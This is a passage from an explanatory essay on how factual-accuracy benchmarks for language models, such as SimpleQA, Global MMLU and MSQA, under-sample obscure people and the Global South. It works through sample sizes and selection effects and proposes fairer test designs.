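Zahra and colleagues also wrote 50 questions on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western science, and these questions scored far better than SimpleQA's. They wrote both the questions and the scoring instructions, so the result shows only that the scores respond to what the researchers had in mind. The audit didn't test how accurately models answer the questions, so it is evidence about SimpleQA's coverage, not models' error rates.

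### How a total score hides a small group

Suppose a model answers 20% of SimpleQA wrongly, and an update doubles its error rate to 40% on the 234 questions about the Global South outside Colombia. Its wrong answers about those countries rise from about 47 to 94, but its overall error rate rises by only

5.4% × 20 points = 1.1 points

A score of 20% on a test of this size has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so a developer could easily mistake the change for noise. If the update also taught the model a list of Colombian founding dates, the model could gain up to 2.7 points and score higher than before.

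Reporting the group separately would reveal the change, provided that the group has enough questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about this many questions in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For error rates of 10% and 15%, this comes to 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 questions. If a test asks five questions about each person and the results for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1.8 times as many, or about 1,230 questions on 246 people.

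Detecting a gap between two groups takes fewer questions about one group when there are many about the other. Zahra and colleagues count 2,891 questions about the Global North in SimpleQA, so its 234 about the Global South could reveal a gap of about seven points between the two regions. Those 234 questions couldn't show whether the errors mainly concern Nigerians or Indians, or women or men.

SimpleQA's selection of hard questions can also hide differences in error rates between groups. Its writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. If writers drafted 1,000 questions about Americans and 1,000 about Nigerians, a model might get 20% of the first set and 40% of the second wrong. Keeping only the questions it got wrong would leave 200 about Americans and 400 about Nigerians, and its error rate would be 100% on both.

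SimpleQA's rule is looser than that, and later models will fail on different questions, but the effect is in the same direction. It may have narrowed the differences between ethnic groups that Ming and colleagues measured on SimpleQA. The number of questions the writers rejected for each group would supply the lost information, but Wei and colleagues don't report it.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

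Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make it more reliable:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with ambiguous or conflicting answers | 1,073 |
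| Remove questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 1,000 |

These steps dealt with the Colombian cluster but added no questions about other places. Haas and colleagues balanced the test by topic and by type of answer, such as a date or a name, but not by region, gender or fame. If the rest of the Global South kept its 5.4% share, the new test has about 54 questions on it. That would be enough to detect only a large gap in error rates, such as 10% versus 27%.

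Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the answers were ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Wei and colleagues had estimated that only about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems. One likely reason for the difference is that Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong. Models are more likely to all be marked wrong on a question if the reference answer is itself wrong. A test that selects difficult questions about obscure people could therefore collect errors in the records about those people and count them as the models' errors.

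The program that grades SimpleQA's answers also had trouble with answers about people who are hard to find. One question asks for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. A model replied that it couldn't find him and that he might have played at a level with little online documentation. When Haas and colleagues ran the program repeatedly on answers like this, it sometimes counted them as attempts and sometimes didn't. Haas and colleagues then gave the program clearer examples of replies that should count as abstentions. Without such a fix, a test can overstate how often models give false answers about obscure people, because models are most likely to give this kind of reply about them.

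### Translated exams

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, has a similar imbalance. Developers often translate it to test models in other languages. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators examine 50 questions from each subject, or 2,850 in total. Of these, 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. (The sample gives every subject equal weight, so the share in the full test may differ.)

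In a sample of MMLU questions, 84.9% of those that required regional knowledge were about North America or Europe. Of those that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% were about Western culture, 1.1% about African cultures and 0.7% about Indigenous ones. The African share works out to only three or four questions. If a developer translates MMLU into Yorùbá, its cultural questions will still be mostly about the West.

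Singh and colleagues also compared how 14 models ranked on different parts of the sample. The rankings changed more on the culturally sensitive questions (5.7 changes on average) than on the others (3.4). However, 56% of the culturally sensitive questions come from the humanities, compared with 10% of the rest, so some models may have moved up or down because of how well they answer humanities questions. The culturally sensitive set is also smaller, which makes its rankings less stable. The coverage figures are therefore more informative than the ranking figures.

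### What newer tests sample

Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, and the current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics.

Jackson and colleagues chose the test's fields partly because they account for 44% of American wages. They acknowledge that all the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. One question, for example, is which Arkansas county contained a 79-acre farm in a 1963 court case. These choices suit a company that wants a model for professional work, but they give the designers no reason to include private people or neglected communities.

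On the current version, Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79% at its highest setting. Its net score (correct minus wrong answers) was 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, answered the smallest share of their missed questions wrongly, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next lowest share at 8%, probably because it declined most questions.

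Artificial Analysis publishes these results by field and, for software, by programming language, but not by country, gender or fame. Readers can therefore check whether a model is less reliable on a rarely used programming language, but not whether it is less reliable on Kenyan law. Its separate multilingual index uses a shortened version of Global-MMLU in 16 languages, including Swahili and Yorùbá. Because that test is multiple-choice, it can't measure how often a model invents facts.

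PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test about people, is closer to the subject, but its published results have also been too general. In its April 2025 system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 33%. For the older o1, the figures were 47% and 16%. The card didn't break down the results by fame, gender or nationality, so it can't show whether o3's additional errors were mainly about obscure people.

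Other tests select famous subjects by design. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes FACTS Parametric, which tests what models know without searching. Its designers collected questions that interested many users, kept the difficult ones and required Wikipedia to support every answer. They wanted to test facts that models had probably seen in training. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran likewise told the writers of ListQA to look for popular subjects.

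Questions that interest many users may not reflect what people worldwide want to know. Zahra and colleagues sampled 600 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and found that 76% were in English. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each. The dataset is older, so the mix of languages may have changed.

Drawing the answers from reference works adds another imbalance. In *FactNet*, a large database built from such sources, 77% of the people with a recorded gender are male and 22% are female. A random sample of 1,000 of those people would include about 770 men, 220 women and 10 people in the remaining category, far too few to measure an error rate for transgender people. Of the subjects with a recorded location, 52% are in Europe or North America.

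### A test built from local sources

For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions in 11 languages from sources such as Japan's national library. The questions cover subjects like local history, beliefs, customs and expressions, and each has a single answer. The researchers looked for English evidence for the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. A test can therefore use questions with single answers, as SimpleQA does, without relying on English-language sources.

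Model rankings also depended on the test. Among the models Chen and colleagues compared across tests, a version of Qwen 3.5 ranked second on SimpleQA and eighth on MSQA, while GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third.

MSQA counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the 21 models, answering 68% of the questions correctly and 30% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 40% correctly, but it declined 39% and gave the fewest wrong answers, at 22%.

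Web search also appears much less helpful on MSQA than on SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect results on SimpleQA Verified when models can use search tools. On MSQA, search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by only 4–5 points and did not improve DeepSeek V3.2's. The studies used different models and search systems, but the choice of questions probably matters too. SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers came from at least two websites, most of them in English according to the audit. A near-perfect score on those questions is little evidence that models can use search to answer questions about someone mentioned on only one web page, written in Thai.

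MSQA has only 80 to 151 questions per language. When models get about half the questions wrong, a comparison of two languages with about 80 questions each can reliably detect only gaps of roughly 22 points or more. Asking every question five times, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces the effect of a model's randomness but doesn't broaden the sample. The questions are also easier in Thai and Portuguese than in Japanese, so a lower score in Japanese doesn't necessarily mean that models know less about Japan. MSQA has no questions in Arabic, Hindi, Swahili or Turkish.

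### Why designers avoid obscure people

Wei and colleagues describe SimpleQA as a test of short questions with a single answer, not as a survey of the world's knowledge. They say it is unknown whether its results carry over to longer answers. The criticism of its coverage therefore applies mainly to people who use its score as a general measure of a model's truthfulness.

Single answers also make the scoring reliable. When Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded responses by hand, they disagreed with the automatic grader on only two. An account of a community's origins would be much harder to grade if its members disagreed about them.

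Requiring two websites as sources protects the test from a single page's mistakes, but it also excludes anyone whose only public record is a staff page or one news story. A designer who drops the rule can include more obscure people but will also end up with more wrong reference answers. Checking the extra answers against archives, or with the people themselves, would reduce those errors but cost much more.

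Testing models on private people also raises an ethical problem, because a public test would have to publish facts about them, such as where they work or how many children they have. A published test for false accusations could teach later models to connect those people with crimes, as the news coverage of Holmen might. The developers of the Apertus models avoided that risk by keeping the names secret, but doing so prevents outside checks.

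### A fairer sample

A fairer test would need a list of people that, unlike BeQu's, doesn't come from Wikipedia. Designers could draw names at random from professional registers, staff directories and local newspapers in several countries. Native speakers would write the questions and find the answers in local records, as they did for MSQA.

The designers would then divide the people by fame and by the groups they want to compare, with about 680 independent questions in each. They would have to keep the easy questions, or at least report how many they removed from each group.

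Equal groups are good for comparisons, but simply averaging them would misrepresent ordinary use. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly for famous people and 30% for obscure people. If 95% of users' questions are about famous people, the error rate in use is

(0.95 × 10%) + (0.05 × 30%) = 11%

If every person counts equally instead, and 99% of people are obscure, the figure is 29.8%. The first figure describes the experience of people who ask questions, and the second that of the people they ask about. Developers could publish both, along with the rate for each group.

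To test models on private people, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to have models describe them and who check the answers themselves, as Martin Monperrus did with his own biography. The researchers would publish only totals and keep the volunteers' names out of any text a model might train on. Volunteers may have distinctive names or large online profiles, so the researchers would need to record both traits and also recruit people with neither.

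Even a large group of volunteers could miss the worst errors, because false accusations may be rare. If none of 680 volunteers received one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 230 (3/680, the usual 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, a chatbot asked about a million private people would falsely accuse about 4,400 of them.
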